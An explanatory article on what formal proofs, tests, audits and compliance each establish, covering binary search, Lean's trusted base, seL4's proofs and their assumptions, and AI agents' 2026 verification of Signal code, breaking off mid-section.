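# Formal verification of software and AI compared with reliance on compliance

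## What proofs, tests, audits and commitments each establish

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program, machine or neural network has a stated property in every case the property covers. Compliance is acting in line with a rule, standard or promise. People who depend on a system they did not build can ask for a proof about it, or they can rely on its developer to follow the rules and on tests, audits and penalties to enforce them. In practice, the two can be combined. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calls for formal verification at its highest level, where a proof is part of the evidence an evaluator examines.

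A proof can establish what a piece of code does, even on inputs nobody has tried. Inspectors and courts mostly examine people and their records to answer questions that a proof cannot settle, such as whether a company shipped that code or whether an engineer reported a fault on time.

### Specifications, models and proofs

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, an exact statement of the property the system should have. For example, a general-purpose AI recently translated zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. It then proved a property of the translation. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's chief architect, shows the three-line specification. It requires that, for every string of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) and every compression level, compressing the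 string and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

A proof establishes only what its specification states, and those three lines leave much open. They do not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy them. They also do not specify what the decompressor must do with a damaged or hostile file that the compressor never produced.

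A formal proof is about a system model because mathematics cannot be applied directly to a chip or a running program. The model is a mathematical description of the program, machine or network, and it specifies details such as what "+" means, how much memory there is, and whether two parts of the program can run at once. The proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements.

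### The arithmetic of testing

A test runs the real program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It needs no system model, an advantage that the binary-search story below illustrates. But there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. A function of one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion cases, and a computer that tries a billion a second tests them all in under five seconds. A function of one 64-bit input has 2^64 cases, about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take about 585 years at the same speed. A function of two 64-bit inputs would take around 10^22 years.

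A proof covers every case at once instead of checking them one at a time, so it can cover infinitely many. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are integers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even.

Testing a sample, however large, does not establish what a proof does. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) reported that computers had checked every starting value up to nearly 300 billion billion, roughly sixteen times 2^64, without finding an exception. Most researchers believed the conjecture, but nobody had proved it, so the next number could still have been an exception.

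### Binary search: a valid proof about the wrong machine

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, low and high, which mark the range where the value could still be. It checks the middle element of that range. If that element is too small, the value can only be to its right, so the program moves low to just past the middle. If it is too large, the program moves high to just before the middle. The program stops when it finds the value or the range is empty.

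The standard proof that binary search works uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every round. Bertrand Meyer, who wrote a series on the algorithm for Communications of the ACM, essentially states it this way: the value is in the list if and only if it is in the stretch between the two current positions. This is true at the start because the stretch is the whole list. Each round keeps it true because the list is sorted and the program discards only elements that are too small or too large. The stretch also gets shorter every round, so the program must stop. If it stops with an empty stretch, the value is not in the list.

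All of this depends on the midpoint lying between low and high. The usual line of code is

mid = (low + high) / 2

and for the whole numbers of mathematics it is plainly right: the average of two numbers, rounded down, lies between them. Many computer languages, though, store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a largest value of 2^31 − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion. Both fit. Their sum, 3.5 billion, does not, and in Java it wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and the program looks for an element at a negative position. The right answer was 1.75 billion.

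Jon Bentley used binary search to teach program proofs in a December 1983 column and again in his book *Programming Pearls*. He proved his version correct and tested it. Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's program contained an overflow bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The bug appears only with lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common by 2006 at Google, where Bloch worked.

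Every step of Bentley's proof is valid for the mathematical integers his system model assumed, but the machine used 32-bit integers. He partly recognized this gap. Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bentley's remark that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards" because it did not rule out run-time errors such as "word overflow".

The repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2. With the same numbers, that is 1.5 billion plus 0.25 billion, and no intermediate result exceeds high. Bloch's first repair for C and C++ also relied on a wrong model of the arithmetic. He corrected it in 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined, so a compiler need not wrap the number around.

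Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. He was right, but tests had missed this bug for as long as the proof had, because nobody ran them on lists large enough to trigger it. A proof that modelled 32-bit addition would have failed at the midpoint step and exposed the bug from the start. Tests help most when they run the program on a real machine, because they then check the model that the proof assumes.

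### Soundness, completeness and four methods of verification

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove every true property in its domain, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. For programs in general, computability theory rules out a tool that is sound, complete and always finishes, so designers have to give up at least one of these properties, and they usually keep soundness.

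SV-COMP, a regular competition for program verifiers, penalises wrong proofs more heavily than false alarms. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) describes an edition with 62 verification tools and 33,353 tasks on C programs. A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for finding a real violation. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. An unsolved task scores zero. The competition also treats "no overflow" as a separate property from five others, which include memory safety and termination. A tool that proves one of the six has not proved the rest, which was also Bentley's difficulty.

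Model checking examines every state that a finite model can reach. For example, two programs might share a printer through a lock. Each program can be idle, waiting or printing, and the lock can be free or taken, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A model checker can go through them all to see whether both programs ever print at once and, if so, list the steps that lead there. Real programs have far too many states for this, so engineers check a simplified version. Meyer (2020), in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, describes the method as exhaustive testing of an abstraction small enough to allow it. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, had dismissed exhaustive testing as impossible in practice. If the checker finds no fault in the simplified version, the original is safe. If it finds one, engineers must work out whether it comes from the program or the simplification.

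Constraint solving, often called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), checks a property by searching for a violation. An engineer gives the solver the constraints 0 ≤ low ≤ high and mid = (low + high) / 2, and asks for values that make mid smaller than low. No such mathematical integers exist, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable", which amounts to a proof. With 32-bit integers, the solver can return low = 1.5 billion and high = 2 billion. The engineer chooses which kind of integer to ask about. Some neural network verifiers also work this way. SMT solvers are large programs with faults of their own. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in the popular solver cvc5 could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs.

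Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximate values, such as ranges instead of numbers. If low and high each lie between 0 and about 2.1 billion, their sum lies between 0 and about 4.3 billion, and the tool correctly warns of an overflow. The repaired line computes low + (high − low) / 2, which cannot overflow because low is at most high. Ranges alone do not record that relationship, so the difference appears to run from −2.1 to 2.1 billion, half of it from about −1.1 to 1.1 billion, and the total up to 3.2 billion. The tool therefore raises a false alarm. The analysis is sound, meaning it misses no overflows, but incomplete, meaning it can flag safe code. An analysis that also tracks how the variables relate to each other can remove the false alarm but takes more computing time.

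Interactive proof suits properties that the automatic methods cannot prove. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, usually using tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Whoever wrote the proof, a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Researchers used this method to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel. The checker's design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* recounts that LCF's programming language allowed a program to create a theorem only by applying inference rules to axioms or earlier theorems.

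### What a proof checker leaves to trust

A small checker is meant to keep errors elsewhere from mattering. In Lean, the kernel checks proofs, and each tactic must give it a complete proof. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness. The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. *Trust*, an explanatory text on Lean's checking, lists the soundness of the logic, the correct implementation of the checker, the compiler that built the checker, the operating system and the hardware.

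In July 2026 one item on that list, Lean's kernel, failed. Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published what he took to be an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) that the work contained a proof that some number never reaches 1, but did not identify one. Kumar then found that the same technique made Lean accept a plainly false statement. The kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of data type. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), malicious code could use the gap to get any theorem accepted. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the bug report.

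A common defence against bugs in a proof checker is to run several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is good for accidental errors but weaker for proofs that a person or AI system has shaped to pass. Kumar's proof passed not only Lean but also a week-old copy of nanoda, the main outside checker for Lean. According to de Moura's account, quoted on the discussion page *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda had an unrelated bug and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed when Lean's was reported.

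The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For these it recommends that the user write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file, build the proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment), export it, and run more than one checker on the export. This process still relies on some assumptions, including that the statement in the trusted file means what its readers think it means.

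Four months after the bug, mathematicians used such a procedure on a very large proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later because experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three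 standard axioms.

This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, and nobody had to follow the argument to get it. It does not show that anybody understands the argument. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026) reported in late November that no conventional, readable explanation was available.

### Commitments, audits, certification and legal duties

Compliance produces a different kind of evidence, which varies with the arrangement. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. By itself, it is evidence of what a developer said it would do and when. Outsiders can later compare whatever conduct they can see with the wording of the promise. A developer that breaks the promise risks its reputation and perhaps its contracts, but it can often rewrite the promise first.

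In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer's claims are true or its conduct follows the rules. The auditor reads records, interviews staff, and inspects or tests samples. The report describes what the auditor could see at the time, so its worth depends on the auditor's access and competence, and on whether the auditor is free to displease whoever pays for the audit.

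Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets a standard, based on tests, documents and inspections. It applies to one version of the product and one edition of the standard. If the developer changes the product, someone must judge whether the old evidence still applies. If the standard omits a hazard, a product can meet every clause and still be dangerous, much as a program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be faulty.

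A legal duty is a requirement that a court or regulator can enforce. It gives developers a reason to comply and can give officials the power to demand documents or testimony. The duty itself is not evidence that developers have complied. That evidence comes from inspections and mandatory reports, and sometimes only from an investigation after harm has occurred.

All of these arrangements rely on tests for much of their evidence about a product's behaviour, so they are also limited by the impracticality of testing 2^64 cases. However, they can cover matters that are hard to state as a theorem, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

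### Four questions for a proof or a promise

Four questions make it possible to compare a theorem with a promise:

1. What does the developer claim?
2. Which specification gives the claim its exact meaning?
3. Under which assumptions does it hold?
4. Whom, and what, must the user still trust?

For zlib in Lean, the claim is that compression loses no data, and the specification is three lines long. This assumes that the input is under 1 GiB and that the computer carries out each operation as the model describes. Someone who runs the compiled program has to trust the proof checker. According to *Trust*, they also have to trust Lean's compiler, which turns the program into C; the C compiler, which turns that into machine code; the operating system; and the hardware.

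Suppose a developer promises to test every release thoroughly for data loss. The only specification is the word "thoroughly". The promise depends on the test files resembling customers' files and on nobody skipping the tests when a deadline is close. The user has to trust the developer for all of this and, if an auditor later reviews the test records, has to trust the auditor too.

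## The seL4 kernel: what a proof about an operating system covers

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs and carries messages between them. Other programs run in a restricted mode and must make a system call to the kernel to do anything that could affect another program. A bug in the kernel can let one program read or overwrite the memory of all the others.

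Mainstream operating systems are far too large to prove correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts them at tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. For 20 million lines, that would mean 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. A microkernel contains only the code that must run with full privileges, while file systems, network code and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4, a microkernel that Heiser and others built in Australia, had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, which was small enough to attempt a proof.

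In the proof assistant Isabelle, the word "sorry" marks a theorem that lacks a complete proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" from the main proof on 29 July 2009, and seL4 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that extended to its source code.

### From specification to C code

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does only what a specification permits, a property they call functional correctness. They used three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. The scheduler, which chooses what runs next, shows how they differ. Suppose two threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor) are ready to run, one with priority 200 and one with priority 100, while a third is waiting for a message.

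The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, or an idle thread that does nothing. If two threads are ready and a third is waiting, the scheduler may pick either ready thread or the idle thread, but not the waiting one.

The executable specification requires the kernel to search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first thread that is ready, so only the thread with priority 200 is now a correct choice. The team wrote this specification as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, ran it on simulated hardware and translated it automatically into Isabelle.

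The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers. To reason about it, the team had to describe the C language in Isabelle, including a model of memory as a table from addresses to bytes. Even the abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words instead of mathematical integers, so the proof had to account for the kind of overflow that Bentley missed in his proof of binary search.

One description refines another if the second permits every behavior of the first. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The executable specification also rules out some behavior that the abstract one permits, such as a scheduler that always chooses the idle thread.

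Nobody can check every possible run of a kernel, so the proof works one step at a time, by a method called forward simulation:

1. Define a relation R that says when a detailed state and an abstract state describe the same situation. For example, the kernel has to record which access rights derive from which others. The abstract specification keeps this record as a tree and the executable specification keeps it as a linked list, so R requires the list to represent the tree.
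2. Take any two states that R relates, and any step the detailed machine can make from there.
3. Show that the abstract machine can make a step of its own, after which R holds again.

If R holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps. For instance, deleting an entry from the list must leave a list that matches the tree after the corresponding deletion.

Most of the work went into invariants, which in this proof had to remain true after every kernel operation rather than after every round of a loop. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement.

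The model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never enters an infinite loop during a system call, whatever arguments a program passes to it.

Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. But they argue that the abstract specification is easier for people to examine because it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts.

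Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification matches the English descriptions in seL4's reference manual, which programmers rely on. One of the hard cases is a call that waits for a signal. The caller stops, other programs make any number of unrelated system calls, and the caller resumes when one of them sends the signal. A programmer reading the manual sees this as one operation, but the proof treats each entry into the kernel separately. Sison's group was joining these pieces in its proofs, which it reported were almost complete for some cases.

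### What the proof cost and what it found

The 2009 proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. Klein and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. They expected that a team using the same approach on a new kernel could do the proof in 6 person-years.

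Use and testing had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were simple slips, including typos, though some could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, and most of the code tested for that value, but one place tested for zero. The team had found the deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on input from user programs, earlier, when it compared the two specifications, so the proof also helped debug the design.

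Heiser (2009) put the cost of the seL4 verification project at $6 million. Industry estimated $10,000 per line of code for an evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest level of Common Criteria, which comes to $87 million for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the proof's cost advantage, since the $87 million is a rule of thumb multiplied by a line count, and the evaluation would also have examined matters outside the theorem, such as how the developer controls changes and delivers the product. Still, such an evaluation would not have established what every line of C does on every input.

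Changes to the kernel require further proof work. One new system call, which combined existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another feature, a single-use right to reply to a message, changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. By 2026 the seL4 proofs had passed a million lines, nearly all of them written before AI systems began to reduce the effort that proofs require.

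### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiled program

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still fail to keep programs apart if the specification is too permissive. Later proofs therefore established security properties of the specification, including integrity and confidentiality. seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and what the holder may do with it. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without the right capability, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's data without authorisation.

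Integrity carries over to the C code by refinement, but confidentiality does not necessarily. Suppose a specification permits the scheduler to run either thread A or thread B, and an implementation picks A when a secret bit is 0 and B when it is 1. The implementation refines the specification because both choices are permitted, but anyone who sees which thread runs learns the bit. A confidentiality proof therefore has to constrain choices that functional correctness leaves open.

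NICTA (2013), the research institute where much of the team worked, presented the first such theorem for a general-purpose kernel. The theorem holds only if devices neither write to memory directly nor deliver interrupts, and it does not cover leaks through timing. Designers also have to configure the system correctly. If they give two components write access to each other's memory, the integrity theorem does not protect either from the other, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains.

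The proof described so far covers only the C code, so users still had to trust the C compiler, GCC, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. One way to avoid trusting GCC is to use a compiler that has been proved correct for every program it could translate, such as Xavier Leroy's C compiler, CompCert. The seL4 team instead used translation validation, in which automatic tools prove that the machine code GCC produced behaves as the C proof assumes. The result applies only to that compilation, so the team must run the tools again whenever the code changes.

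The precaution is reasonable, because in 2026 the developers had to work around a bug in GCC 14.2, which miscompiled the call a RISC-V program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

### Which machines have which proofs

seL4 runs on many more machines than its proofs cover. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the exact combinations of processor and build settings, and the project's news and release notes record the proofs it finished in 2026. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, from the research group that created the kernel, gives the architectures where the proof reaches the compiled program. In autumn 2026 the position was roughly this:

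| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled program matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, hosting virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, mixed-criticality version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| Intel, 64-bit | Yes | No | No |
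| More than one processor core | In progress | No | No |

The mixed-criticality version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor under strict time limits, a feature car makers want. The proof for Intel left out the "fast path", an optimised route for the most common messages, as did the proof for standard RISC-V when the list was written.

The row on multiple cores applies to nearly every modern computer. A kernel running on one core executes its steps in a definite order, but on two cores the steps can interleave in a vast number of ways, and each core can alter data the other is using. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, a talk from a company that maintains the proofs, Lewis (2024) calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel but adds in a footnote that this is true "only when running on a single core".

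A buyer who hears that a product "runs seL4" learns little about which theorem applies, because that depends on the hardware and the build settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists the Banana Pi BPI-F3, a hobbyist RISC-V board, with no proof. Until July 2026, two of the default settings on Arm differed from those the proofs used.

### What the proofs assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine. In 2026 some of these assumptions turned out to be false.

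Some kernel operations cannot be written in C. On Arm, entering the kernel, leaving it and controlling the hardware directly take about 340 lines of assembly, which is code close to the processor's own instructions. The proofs assume these lines are correct, including those for the context switch, in which the kernel saves one thread's registers (the processor's small internal stores) and loads another's. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed that on Arm processors hosting virtual machines the kernel had failed to switch one register, even in verified configurations. A thread with the right timing could overwrite a value that another thread was about to read.

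The proofs also leave out the details of caches, which hold copies of recently used memory close to the processor. The proofs assume that the code managing the caches works and has no other effect on the kernel. The same release fixed a critical bug in this code. A program could ask a 32-bit Arm kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault and the system crashed. Every earlier version had this bug, including the verified ones. An attacker would have needed unusual privileges, which the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components.

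So a kernel proved never to crash could still crash. As with Bentley's proof, the theorem was valid and an assumption was false, but the seL4 team had written the assumption down, so people knew where to look for the error.

About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel, and the proof covers only what happens after they finish. If they leave memory in a bad state, the proof does not apply.

Processors translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, and this translation also affects the kernel's own reads and writes. The team worked out by hand which conditions keep the kernel's view of memory stable, then proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle could not detect a missing condition, and the seL4 Foundation says explicitly that readers have to trust the team on this point.

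A network card often writes incoming data straight into memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access, or DMA. Ordinary drivers cannot break the kernel's security, but a faulty driver for such a card can make it overwrite the kernel. The system's builder has to leave these devices out, verify their drivers, or use a hardware unit that limits where each device can write. None of the proofs for the configurations listed by the seL4 Foundation covers that unit.

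The hardware must also behave as the model predicts. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and so can Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that it disturbs the rows next to them.

Finally, the proofs about behaviour don't cover speed. Every system call finishes, but functional correctness doesn't limit how long it takes. Researchers once calculated worst-case times for an older Arm processor. Sillitoe (2026) calls that analysis "completely meaningless" for today's kernel, which has changed too much. Heiser, however, reports a new analysis for some RISC-V processors. Timing also matters for secrecy, as two attacks showed in 2018.

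### Spectre and Meltdown

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain that Spectre exploits.

Suppose a program checks that an index i lies inside a table, reads the byte at position i, and uses that byte to choose an entry in a second table. An attacker first supplies many valid indexes, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass. The attacker then supplies an index outside the table, where a secret byte is stored, say 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and fetches entry 83 of the second table. When the check fails, the processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. An attacker who can time reads of the second table's 256 entries will find that entry 83 loads fastest, which reveals the secret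 byte.

Meltdown used a similar trace to read the kernel's own memory. On affected processors, mainly Intel's, a forbidden read could fetch data before the processor enforced the ban. Many kernels keep their memory inside every program's address space and rely on the processor to keep the program out. seL4 had this layout in 2009, and Klein and colleagues proved, as one of their invariants, that the kernel always maintains it.

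Neither attack refutes any part of the seL4 proofs, because both take place in parts of the processor that the model leaves out. In the model, a read that fails its check never happens, and there is no clock to tell a fast read from a slow one. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels. Conventional functional tests would not have caught the problem either, because every instruction gave the correct result.

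Sison describes a defence called time protection, under which two programs that must not communicate should never share hardware whose state affects speed. The kernel can give each program its own part of a large cache. Smaller caches cannot be divided this way, so the kernel must empty them when it switches programs. It must then wait until a fixed time, because the time taken to empty a cache can also leak information. The Intel-type and Arm processors that an earlier member of the group tested lacked instructions to clear some of this hardware, and software cannot fully make up for that. With researchers at ETH Zürich, the group has since built a RISC-V design with the missing instructions. It is now extending the seL4 proofs to cover time protection, assuming the hardware provides those instructions.

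### Proofs about processors

The proofs about seL4's compiled code rely on a mathematical description of what each of the processor's instructions does. Researchers can reduce what they must take on trust by proving properties of that description, and then of the circuit meant to implement it.

CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, adds capabilities to the hardware. An ordinary pointer holds only a memory address. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the region it may reach, and the processor blocks any access outside them, which prevents many of the memory errors that C allows. *Formal CHERI* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports machine-checked proofs of key security properties for Morello, Arm's prototype of such a processor. The proofs cover the instruction set, where a flaw would appear in every chip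 that followed the design and probably could not be repaired after sale. They do not show that Arm's circuit follows the instruction set.

Louis-Emile Ploix and colleagues tackled that next step in 2025 for CHERIoT-Ibex, a much smaller CHERI processor meant for embedded devices. They proved that its circuit design reads and writes memory exactly as the formal instruction set requires, so the circuit's logic no longer has to be trusted for those operations. The verification tools and the factory that turns the design into silicon still do. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the processor takes to read and write. The result does not complete the seL4 proof, because CHERIoT-Ibex lacks the memory-management hardware that seL4 needs.

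### Attacks and bugs in practice

Because these proofs rest on so many assumptions, it is fair to ask whether systems that have them fail less often. The best-known attempt to find out by attacking such systems was HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the 2010s. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A "red team" of professional attackers had been able to take over the original quadcopter but could not take over the rebuilt one. On the helicopter, which used seL4, the attackers started with control of a compartment running Linux and still could not reach the flight controls.

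DARPA later invited visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of proof, because the HACMS teams also divided the software into compartments and wrote much of it in safer languages, which would have helped without the proof. A failed attack also tests only what the attackers thought of in the time they had.

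The seL4 Foundation says that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody had found a functional defect in code the proof covers. The project is reporting on itself, but its code and proofs are public and it publishes its faults in detail. Three other releases fixed bugs in configurations without a proof. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists a fix for a crash in a multicore configuration, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) lists a fix for a crash in an Intel configuration. Version 16 fixed a bug on Intel processors that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run their own code inside the kernel.

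Outsiders tested CompCert in a similar way. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and compared the results from different compilers. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle end, the part that rearranges code to make it faster. CompCert had none there, and the few bugs they found in it were in parts that its proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is better evidence than the drone trials, because the same test ran on compilers with and without a proof, and the difference appeared in the part that Leroy had proved correct.

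Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay in agreement. Most were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols the computers use to agree, where unverified systems often go wrong. Some of the bugs could crash a server or return wrong results, so they mattered to users even though they lay outside the theorem.

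For version 17, later in 2026, the seL4 developers audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and fixed several security problems. The AI company Anthropic reported some of these problems.

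## The Signal protocol and other code verified by AI agents in 2026

The seL4 team spent about 11 person-years proving about 8,700 lines of C correct. In 2026 AI agents wrote much longer proofs in weeks. These agents are language models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that its agents had verified part of the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the Signal protocol.

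### What Signal's encryption has to guarantee

Before two phones can exchange private messages, they must share a secret that nobody else knows. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, lets them agree on this secret even if the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already left the necessary information on a server. PQXDH combines a conventional key exchange with one designed to resist quantum computers.

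After that, the phones change keys with every message. In simplified form, both start with a chain key, C0. A one-way function turns C0 into a message key, M1, and a new chain key, C1. The phones use M1 for the first message and delete C0, then compute M2 and C2 from C1, and so on. A thief who copies C5 from a phone can compute M6 and every later key in the chain, but cannot run the function backwards to recover M1 through M5. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier keys forward secrecy.

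The phones regularly exchange fresh public keys and mix the resulting secret into the chain. A thief who stole C5 but has lost access to the phone does not know that secret, so the later keys are safe. This property, called post-compromise security, does not help against an intruder who keeps access to the secrets, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out. Signal's current design, the Triple Ratchet, adds a post-quantum component to this scheme.

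A coding mistake can make a program insecure even if its design is sound. If a program failed to delete C0, it would still send and receive every message correctly, and ordinary tests would pass. But a thief who found C0 could compute every key in the chain. A proof about the design alone would not rule out this mistake.

### How people and agents divided the work

The team began by setting the scope and writing instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications or proofs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Before working on Signal itself, the agents described in Lean how an AArch64 processor, the 64-bit Arm type found in most phones, carries out instructions and how Linux runs a process on it.

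Next, people and a mix of AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), which quotes DeepMind at length, reports that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents powered by DeepMind's Gemini model then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million lines concern the protocol's mathematics, and the other 5.3 million connect it to individual machine instructions. Lean's kernel checked the proofs. The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of "over three million lines".

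Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to examine. This is a weaker safeguard than the review of the specifications, because the agents chose what the people would read. Lean checks the proofs anyway, so this weakness matters mainly for definitions, where an agent could overlook its own misunderstanding.

DeepMind says the work took four weeks, but that figure doesn't show how much computing and staff time it required. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, drawing on an article in Wired, reports that DeepMind had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work and has not disclosed what the project cost.

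### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The proof concerns a small command-line program linked to libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers setting up a session between two people and exchanging messages, but not key generation. This exclusion matters because messages are not secret if a phone generates predictable keys.

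The agents verified the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler that produced it. The seL4 team also removed the need to trust the compiler, using one proof about the C code and a second proof that the compiled program matched it.

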